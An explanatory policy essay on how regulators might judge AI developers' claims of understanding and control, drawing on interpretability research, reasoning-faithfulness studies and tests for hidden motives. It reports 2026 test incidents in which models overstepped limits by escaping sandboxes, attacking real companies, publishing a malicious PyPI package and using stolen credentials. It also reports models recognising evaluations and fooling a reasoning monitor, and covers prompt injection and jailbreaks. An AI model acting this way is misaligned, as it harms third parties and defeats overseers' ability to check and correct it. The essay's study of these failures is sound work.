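# How regulators should weigh developer claims about understanding and controlling their AI models

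## What do developers say about their models, and why is it hard to judge?

Governments depend on the artificial intelligence companies they regulate for much of what they know about the technology. A few companies develop the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They train the models on their own machines, usually test them before anyone else does, and choose much of what to publish. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, complained that only the firms that made new models had been testing them for safety. He said nobody should rely on those firms to mark their own homework, the Press Herald reported.

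When a legislature or an agency asks whether a model is safe, it tends to begin with what the developer tells it. The developer may offer an assurance, which is a statement that it understands or controls its model, or a disclaimer, which is a statement that it does not or cannot. Either one may affect what the law requires of the company, so the company has a stake in which one the regulator believes.

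### The Andreessen Horowitz letters

Days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI testing in the autumn of 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent him an open letter objecting to it. Engineers call a model a "black box" when nobody can trace its outputs to reasons that people can follow. Advocates of safety rules often allude to this problem, the firm wrote, but "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which in its view ensured the integrity of open-source models (models that anyone may download and run). The firm repeated the sentence in written evidence to a House of Lords committee, and Martin Casado, one of its general partners, made the same claim at a bipartisan US Senate forum.

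The signatures gave the letter much of its authority. Meta's then head of AI research Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others signed it. The Press Herald named three company heads among the signers: Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, Amjad Masad of Replit and Tobi Lütke of Shopify.

Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, objected at once. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares collected his reply and several others in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their book on the dangers of advanced AI. In January 2025, fourteen months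 after the letter, Nanda and more than twenty other researchers, some of them at Anthropic, published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long paper whose title suggests that the problem had not been resolved.

Casado and Carmack, two of the people behind the claim, both admitted it was wrong. Casado did so under questioning. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the statement and called it "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Neither admission seems to have reached the people who had received the claim. The journalist Garrison Lovely and a co-author found in *Lies and deception* (2024) that Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter timeline months after retracting it. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory contacted the American or British government to correct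 the record. All these writers openly criticize the firm, and they could have missed a private correction. Casado's and Carmack's admissions are harder to discount because they came from the firm's own side.

The House of Lords committee does not appear to have accepted the claim. In its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), it cited the firm's evidence on competition and on the danger of a "government-protected cartel". On the black box, it relied on the charity Sense about Science, and wrote that tracing how a model gets from an input to an output is not always possible, though efforts to improve this were under way. The committee was well placed to notice the discrepancy, because it had heard 41 expert witnesses, received over 900 pages of written evidence and had an Oxford professor of computer science as its adviser. An official who had only the letter would have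 seen a well-known economist, a celebrated programmer and Meta's head of AI research all vouching for something false.

Legislators had reason to care whether the claim that models were no longer opaque was true. The US Senate's roadmap for AI policy, which is the starting point for *On AI "Black Boxes"* in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, noted that black-box systems may raise questions about whether the companies behind them obey existing laws. If the models were no longer opaque, that reason for new rules would disappear.

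### How a model is made

Outsiders found the claim credible partly because it fits the way people imagine software. A programmer writes an instruction, the computer carries it out, and anyone who wants to know why the computer did something can read the instruction. Older systems did work like this, including some very capable ones. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, contained many numbers, and its engineers had put each one there for a purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the engineers could have explained exactly what each number meant and roughly how the program would play if they changed it.

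Engineers train a language model rather than writing its rules by hand. They write a training program and design a network, which is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the network produces nonsense. The training program shows it a passage of text with the next word withheld, and the network assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The program measures how far those probabilities were from the actual next word. For every weight, it works out whether raising or lowering the value slightly would reduce the error, then moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times over a large share of the text on the internet. Developers then fine-tune the model by adjusting the weights further with smaller and more carefully chosen material, so that it answers questions,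 follows instructions and declines some requests.

A professor of machine learning told the Lords inquiry in September 2023 that researchers had first tried and failed to reproduce human language through logic and the analysis of grammar. They made progress once they let machines reconstruct human thinking from data that humans had produced, the professor said in oral evidence published by UK Parliament.

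The developer ends up with a working model but no explanation of how it works. In a simple statistical model, such as one a bank uses to score loans, each weight belongs to a named feature like income or past debts, so the bank can report how much each feature counted. A large network forms its own features during training, and they have no labels. The developer can read every weight and rerun any calculation exactly, but may still be unable to say why the model gave one answer rather than another. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds and getting a lecture on quantum fields, which may be correct in every detail but doesn't explain the gears.

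Opacity differs from secrecy. A regulator could obtain many of a developer's secrets by demanding them, including test results, training data and incident reports. It may not be able to obtain an explanation of the model's inner workings, because the developer may not have one. Even if the regulator seized the weights, it would see the same unlabelled numbers that the developer sees.

Developers often say that they don't understand how their models work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought it "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made similar admissions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that models were widely considered inscrutable for decades before researchers such as Chris Olah began studying their inner workings. He adds that this opacity also makes it harder to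 judge whether an AI system is sentient. These disclaimers need to be read as carefully as developers' assurances, because "we don't understand it" can mean several things.

### Four senses of "understand" and four of "control"

The table separates eight claims that the two words commonly cover. The examples are illustrations, not findings about any particular product.

| Claim | What the developer asserts | Example |
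|---|---|---|
| Understanding the mechanism | It knows what the model's internal parts do | "This group of numbers keeps track of who is speaking." |
| Understanding one output | It knows what caused a particular answer | "It got the sum wrong because it took the decimals for dates." |
| Predicting behaviour | It can forecast what the model will do in new situations | "It will refuse to explain nerve agents in any language." |
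| Detecting hidden faults | It would find a concealed defect if there were one | "No secret phrase makes it write insecure code." |
| Shaping behaviour in training | The model acquired the habits its makers intended | "It admits when it does not know." |
| Blocking misuse | People cannot get dangerous help from it | "Our filter stops requests for bomb recipes." |
| Containing an agent | A model that acts through software tools stays within set limits while it works | "It cannot reach the internet from the test machine." |
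| Altering or shutting down | The developer can change or withdraw the model after release | "We can switch this version off for every customer tonight." |

A developer can truthfully claim to understand one of its model's mistakes and still know little about how the model works. In late 2024 the research lab Transluce studied why a small Meta model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The lab had gathered statistics on which kinds of text most excited each position inside the network, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When Llama got the question wrong, some of the most active positions were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and in a calendar or a Bible 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those positions, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but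 said that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program, and that knowing roughly what millions of positions relate to is far from knowing the full meaning of any one of them.

Tests can help predict how a model will usually behave without revealing its hidden faults, and this difference matters for safety. If a model behaves well in a hundred thousand test conversations, that is fairly good evidence that it will behave well in similar ones. It is much weaker evidence that the model has no concealed defect, because someone may have tampered with the training data so that the model misbehaves only when it meets a rare trigger, or the model may deliberately underperform when tested. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memorandum from the evaluation company Apollo Research, Pistillo and Stix (2025) wrote that tests can catch a model misbehaving,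 but that they knew of no test that can guarantee a model is disposed to behave as intended. A developer may therefore be telling the truth when it says it tested a model and found no defects, but a regulator would be mistaken to take this as a claim that the model has none.

Officials have already had to distinguish two meanings of "control" in practice. US defence guidance, which Pistillo and Stix summarise, calls a system reliable if it dependably does what its designers built it to do and avoids undesirable behaviour. It calls a system governable if the agency using it can disengage or deactivate it when it misbehaves. A chatbot that invents legal cases is unreliable, but it is still governable if it runs on a server its owner can unplug. An open-source model may be reliable but not governable, because it can't be recalled once thousands of strangers hold copies. The House of Lords committee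 recorded that open models leave fewer options for recalling or fixing a harmful product.

Andreessen Horowitz relied on that limitation in 2024, a year after its letter to the President, when it campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It argued that the bill's emergency shutdown provision would kill open-source AI. That argument makes sense only if developers of open models cannot shut down the copies other people hold, so it amounts to a disclaimer of control. (Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it had never required developers to be able to shut down derivative models they no longer held.) The firm had earlier told the President that the integrity of open-source models was assured. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since integrity and the ability to shut a model down are different things. But an official who treated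 both as "control" might have taken the assurance to mean that developers could shut down their models.

The 2023 sentence also conflated understanding with control. It went from a claim that the logic of models had become transparent to a conclusion about their integrity, as if seeing a fault meant being able to remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to see a billion dollars go to interpretability, but they say that reading what happens inside a model does not automatically let anyone rearrange it. Control also doesn't always require understanding. A filter that blocks requests for bomb recipes can work without anyone knowing how the model behind it learned chemistry.

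### What to record about a claim

A regulator who wants to weigh such statements later has to write down four things about each one when it is made.

One difficulty is that speakers differ in what they know. A chief executive speaks for the company but may know the technical work only at second hand. A researcher may know one part of it well, a former employee's knowledge stops when they leave, and an investor may have no direct knowledge. Andreessen Horowitz was an investor, so its letter to the President was not strictly an assurance in the sense used here, though it came close because Mensch, whose company builds models, also signed it. The firm was open about its stake. In an August 2024 letter opposing the California legislation, it described holdings in nearly 100 AI development firms, including open-source developers, and in July 2026 it signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI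 Leadership*, an open letter in favour of openly released models. Where many people sign, the record should show what each of them was in a position to know. Carmack signed the letter to the President without carefully reading its sentence on interpretability, so his signature was not evidence for that claim.

The exact wording of a claim also matters, as do the model it refers to and the sense in which its words are used. "Resolved" came with no model, method or named piece of research, so nobody could test it against anything in particular. The strength of a claim matters as well, and paraphrase tends to change it. Andreessen Horowitz told the public that SB 1047 would make developers prove their models "can't possibly" be used for certain hazardous purposes. Lovely and a co-author showed that the bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. If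 a company truthfully says it could not meet the stricter standard, regulators still don't know whether it could meet the one in the bill.

The consequences of making a misleading claim also depend on where a developer makes it. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury, and a company that misleads investors in a securities filing risks lawsuits and enforcement. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and known risks, contains specific claims that outsiders can compare with how the model later behaves. A remark to a journalist usually carries no such exposure, and an open letter to a president is closer to that than to sworn testimony. Evidence to a parliamentary committee falls somewhere between, because deliberately misleading Parliament can be a contempt, though Parliament seldom punishes anyone for it.

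Finally, the consequences of being wrong depend on who makes the claim and in what setting. The 2023 claim seems to have led only to a little embarrassment on social media. California's legislators have since tried to penalize some false or misleading statements by frontier developers. According to an analysis prepared for the California Assembly, amendments to the bill exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and lowered the maximum civil penalty from $10 million. A signatory who had not proofread the 2023 letter might struggle to show that its claim was reasonable. But the duty applies only to developers, so an investment firm that sent the same letter today would still not be covered.

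## How well does anyone understand and control these models today?

By late 2026, developers could explain some of what happens inside a model and had made models much harder to hijack. They could not reliably find faults they hadn't been told to look for, and in several tests that year they failed to stop their models from accessing other people's computers. Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, and much of it is unflattering to them.

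### Finding features and tracing a computation

A model's neurons, the small units that pass numbers to one another, are hard to interpret individually. The model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers get round this by training another network to imitate part of the model. This second network has a very large number of units but uses only a few at a time, so each unit, called a feature, often stands for one recognisable thing. Researchers label a feature by collecting the passages of text that activate it and looking for what they have in common.

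In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". For that prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer, discarded the weak links, and grouped features with related meanings. The resulting diagram led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, with another link directly from Dallas to Austin. Because the diagram described the imitation, they tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

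The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they wrote, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Wherever the imitation diverges from the original model, the diagram contains an error term that nobody can interpret. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

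Labour is becoming less of an obstacle to reading these diagrams. A trained person needs an hour or two to get the overall picture from one diagram, but *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way to automate the labelling. Faster labelling will not recover the parts of the computation that the imitation misses.

Anthropic's newer method does without the diagrams. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took the list of numbers that a model holds at one point in its calculation and trained a copy of the model to describe that list in English. They trained another copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. They scored the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

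1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt numbers) ÷ (average squared distance of the originals from their mean)

Guessing the mean every time earns 0 and a perfect reconstruction earns 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score means that the description carries information about the numbers, but the English can still be false. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as phrases that aren't in the text the model was reading. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other means. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian, the idea that the user's first language was Russian kept recurring in the descriptions. That led the team to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. In another check, they edited a description so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit"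 became "mouse", converted it back into numbers and fed the change to the model. The rhyme changed about half the time.

A developer can truthfully say that it has diagnosed particular behaviours by examining a model's internals, but no comparable evidence supports a claim to know how a whole model works.

### Does written reasoning explain an answer?

The easiest explanation to obtain for a single answer is the one the model supplies. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a reader can easily mistake those steps for the cause of the answer. To test whether the steps reveal what influenced the answer, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that the user favours it. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges the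 hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that it did so in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depended on how responses were classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A developer that quotes a single faithfulness figure should therefore explain how the figure was measured.

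A model's final answer often leaves out influences that its reasoning mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases where a hint had swayed a model. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it. The count relied on keywords, so some of those mentions may not acknowledge that the hint determined the answer. Even so, regulators will usually learn more from a model's raw reasoning than from its account of itself in a chat.

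The written reasoning of frontier models may be getting less useful for detecting misbehaviour. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the reasoning of its new flagship, Astra, was less likely to reveal misbehaviour than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI was still investigating the causes. It warned that if later models continued the trend, it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors" with its current monitoring. Regulators therefore shouldn't assume that an assurance about one model's reasoning also holds for its successor.

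### Hidden faults and Amodei's 2027 target

Amodei's essay also set a goal that outsiders can check. He wrote that Anthropic was aiming to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He separately bet that interpretability would become a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic cannot use the later date to excuse missing the 2027 goal, because the two dates apply to different claims.

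The closest thing so far to a measure of how well developers understand their models comes from a test Anthropic ran on one of its own. The company trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An auditor then had to work out the motive. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the May research, reports that auditors using the new method succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that had planted the motive. Without the method, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Earlier tools had let auditors succeed by leading them to the training data responsible. A developer can normally search its own training data, but a real fault may leave few or no traces there.

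Finding one planted motive in a small, old model about one time in seven falls far short of reliably detecting most problems. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic has weeks left and will almost certainly miss. If it means by the end of 2027, the company has another year, and the field moves quickly. Amodei did not define "reliably", "most" or "model problems", so Anthropic could also choose definitions that let it declare success. A regulator could settle the terms in advance by having outsiders plant faults and asking what share the company's auditors find and how many false alarms they raise.

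*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, written by someone who once held the opposite view, argues that interpretability research is not a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that if their own method found nothing wrong with a model, this should only slightly reduce suspicion that the model is dangerous, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

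### Predicting behaviour from tests

Developers predict a model's behaviour mainly by testing it, and models increasingly show signs of recognising the tests. Descriptions produced by Anthropic's new method indicated awareness of a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, against less than 1% of real conversations. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo told OpenAI that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned, meaning disposed to act as its developers intend, because of these mentions and because Apollo had only three days to examine the model.

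Even a perfect score on a safety test may not predict how a model will behave in other settings. When OpenAI launched Astra, it announced that the model had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. In the system card, OpenAI described what appears to be the same test, in which it had planted two tempting services inside unusually difficult hacking exercises. It cautioned that a zero on this test did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

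The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a different test, using hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Everything in the exercises was simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how far Astra's reasoning about the possibility of a simulation had influenced its actions. These results are all compatible, but a legislator who heard only "0%" would expect far more of the model than the evidence supports.

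### The 2026 test incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. The models then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI has since traced the incident to especially difficult problems in a set of hacking exercises. It says that models behave this way in coding work generally because they are too eager to finish a task and tend to treat anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. It is less clear who was monitoring the models at the time. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report that monitoring was off during earlier OpenAI tests.

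The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Each incident began as an exercise in which the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises, knew that a configuration error had left the internet connection open.

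In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

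Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It was cautiously optimistic because the newest model had stopped.

By September, Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and recklessness instead, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had written. It had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding context, were much more likely to take it as a sign that a system was real. The research model whose restraint had encouraged the company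 kept attacking in most of its reruns. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic had the transcripts, the weights and its own interpretability team, but it still had to correct its first explanation of these outputs less than two months later. It deserves credit for publishing the correction. But an official who ended their inquiry in July would have recorded a configuration error and might have asked only for better network settings.

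Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Better settings would not have prevented it, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

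### Training, filters and the off switch

Training can greatly change a model's behaviour. In a replica of one of these hacking exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In OpenAI's simulated workplace tasks, harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for Astra. With the default user instructions, which tell the model when to ask permission, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

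Developers know less about why a habit appears or fades. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, though adding more alignment training exercises reduced such reasoning. Newer models are also not better in every respect. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic ranked the model's behaviour roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 and ahead of most earlier Claude models, but disclosed that it sometimes acted recklessly. By September, the company was describing Mythos 5 as an apparent outlier for poor performance on the traits involved in the incidents.

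Developers also put filters around a model, but they had removed these for the tests that went wrong. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells for general use, would have blocked all three main incidents, and that those in its coding product would have blocked two. A separate monitor that examines written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it accepted the model's statements that nothing was real.

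Percentages for resistance to attack mean little without the number of attempts. In a common attack called prompt injection, someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the model will read while working for someone else. Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's own test, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, used 1,810 attacks of its own and allowed up to 15 tries per scenario. It estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

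The two tests differ, but repetition alone would produce a gap. A determined attacker will try more than once, and if each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.21%, that is about 3% for 15 attempts and 88% for a thousand. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a guide.

Resistance to hijacking is also weak evidence of how a model behaves when nobody has hijacked it. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmarks. In July Anthropic disclosed what the same model had done on PyPI.

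A developer can stop a model that runs on its own machines, but only after someone notices a problem, and stopping the model does not return stolen credentials. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day its staff found suspicious transcripts. By then the earliest incidents it knew of were about three months old, and the first two victims it reached had noticed nothing. PyPI's own security systems had removed the malicious package.

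### Where MIRI and Dean Ball disagree

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, campaigns for a halt to the race to build more powerful AI. Its memorandum *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* argues that engineers can only patch faults by trial and error, with little insight into their causes. It gives the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Musk complained that changing Grok's instructions did not reach the deeper problem. The memorandum adds that people have found ways to talk every model so far out of its intended behaviour, often within hours of release.

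Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, is impatient with complaints about black boxes, but he too describes networks as grown and believes that some of what they contain will never have a rational explanation. He doesn't regard this as a flaw, since markets and evolution also produce order without a designer. He thinks regulators should stop presuming that every complex system can be rationally explained. He expects engineers to make models "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable".

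Ball and MIRI's factual disagreement is over how well developers can predict a model's behaviour. Ball thinks engineers can make that behaviour dependable without fully explaining it. MIRI holds that a model's friendly manner reveals little about what is going on inside it, and that a model that recognises a test can pass by acting innocent. Misbehaviour has fallen steeply from one model to the next, which supports Ball, and much of MIRI's evidence comes from older models or contrived scenarios. But Anthropic admitted that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, and Apollo could conclude little from Astra's good scores. On present evidence, Ball's optimism is reasonable for common tasks under familiar conditions, while MIRI's pessimism better fits the rare and hostile conditions that laws on catastrophic risk mainly exist to address.

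| Type of claim | What present evidence supports | What would be an overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the mechanism | Researchers can label many features and trace some computations | "We know how the model works." |
| Understanding one output | Experiments on the model can sometimes confirm what caused an answer | "Its written reasoning shows why it did that." |
| Predicting behaviour | A measured rate on a named test, for similar conditions | "It never exceeds its authority." |
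| Detecting hidden faults | Auditors find some planted faults, and new tools help | "We looked inside and it is clean." |
| Shaping behaviour in training | Training makes many kinds of misbehaviour rarer | "We have trained that out of it." |
| Blocking misuse | Safeguards stop most known attacks and force attackers to try more often | "Nobody can get dangerous help from it." |
| Containing an agent | Particular barriers held when somebody checked them | "It cannot leave the test environment." |
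| Altering or shutting down | The developer can stop copies on its own servers once it notices a problem | "We can always stop it before it does harm." |

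## What does a developer gain by claiming control, and by disclaiming it?

Anthropic and OpenAI published much of the evidence that their own models misbehave, so regulators can't simply assume that developers exaggerate their control. Claiming control can help or hurt a developer, and so can disclaiming it. The table lists the usual motives.

| | Helps the speaker | Harms the speaker |
|---|---|---|
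| Assurance | Wins customers and government contracts; supports the case for lighter rules | Gives courts and customers a promise to enforce; implies that the company could have prevented any harm; worries anyone who fears the company's power |
| Disclaimer | Limits liability and duties to explain; hints at how powerful the model is; attracts money for safety research; supports rules that rivals would struggle to meet | Loses sales; invites restrictions; alarms investors |

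In a 2023 letter, Andreessen Horowitz used an assurance to argue for lighter rules. Wanting to win contracts can be just as strong a motive for giving assurances. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon, hours after the Pentagon said it would drop Anthropic. According to the news site The Information, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told his staff that the safety measures in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". He was accusing OpenAI of giving an empty assurance to win business. But Anthropic had just lost that business, so he also had a motive to criticize the deal.

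An assurance can also backfire. A jailbreak, which is a way of talking a model past its safeguards, does more damage when the company has offered those safeguards as its reason for selling a powerful model to everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, describing it as a model in the same class as the restricted Mythos but with extra guardrails. Within about a week, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both. According to Masnick (2026), who writes for the blog Techdirt, the trigger was a jailbreak that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government to. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traced the affair to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

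Disclaimers often appear in contracts, where they move responsibility to the customer. Anthropic's usage policy forbids applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". Anthropic can cite the policy if a customer ignores it and something goes wrong. Companies in other industries have gone further and used opacity as a legal defence.

Disclaimers can also bring in money. A laboratory that calls interpretability an unsolved problem is also making a case for funding interpretability research. And if a developer persuades legislators that models are dangerous, the resulting rules may hurt its rivals more than they hurt the developer. A testing requirement that costs, say, $10 million a year could put a start-up out of business but would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue.

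### Alarm, promotion or a bid for favourable rules

These motives are hardest to separate when executives warn about their own products. In September 2026, after a resignation in the industry, AI executives called for a slowdown while companies were preparing share offerings. People commonly interpret such warnings in three ways.

Some people take developers' warnings as sincere alarm. Anthropic wants them read this way, and says its founders started the company believing that the most capable AI systems should also be the safest. MIRI thinks the danger is real whatever the executives' motives. Even the judges who ruled against Anthropic in September wrote that they had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions" in shaping how Claude behaves.

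Others see such claims as promotion. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations could use it at first. Masnick wrote that, depending on one's perspective, this was either the greatest marketing hype ever or appropriate caution, and was probably somewhere in between. People in the industry had told him the tool was good and useful, but not magical. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, accused the company of exploiting the talks for public relations.

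A third group suspects developers of seeking favourable rules. Andreessen Horowitz warned the House of Lords about a "government-protected cartel". In 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to capture regulation, and in 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a similar charge against Anthropic. These critics have their own interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in firms that new rules would burden, and LeCun worked at the time for Meta, which was giving its models away. Masnick also noticed that venture capitalists who had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful models cheered when the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models.

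The September calls fit all three readings. An executive about to sell shares has good reason not to frighten buyers, so a warning at that point suggests sincerity. But an executive who says progress is dangerously fast is also telling investors that the product is extraordinary. A slowdown that applied to everyone might also preserve the leading companies' advantage.

The subject of the warning is one of several kinds of evidence that would help to tell the readings apart. A developer that warns its model is dangerously good at hacking admits a risk but also advertises a capability. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, one of several incidents reported in Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. Admitting a specific, embarrassing fault like this is poor advertising, although a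 company may still do so to get ahead of a leak or to look honest.

Whom the proposed rule would bind also matters. A bid for advantage is an unlikely explanation if an executive supports a limit that would stop the company's own next model but leave smaller rivals alone, and a likely one if the limit would fall mainly on open-source developers or firms that are catching up. A company's refusal to slow down on its own is weak evidence of insincerity, because it may want everyone to stop but believe that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful. Regulators would learn more from whether it is willing to accept an enforceable agreement that includes inspections.

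Regulators can also compare what executives say to different audiences. Securities law requires a company preparing to sell shares to describe its risks to investors. If executives warn the public of catastrophe but the prospectus describes the danger as remote, the company is misleading at least one audience. A prospectus that matches the public warnings proves less, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and can easily add many vague ones. Specific incidents and figures deserve more attention, as do private messages written before anyone was thinking about a share sale.

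None of this evidence would settle whether a warning is correct, because an executive can be right or wrong whatever their motive. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the attention it got for Mythos in April, but within months it disclosed that Mythos 5 had broken into real systems. Officials can often test a claim about a model's abilities directly, and they should do so before spending much time on why someone made it.

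### What Anthropic told the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) produced an unusually full record of a developer claiming and disclaiming control at the same time. Much of it appears in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

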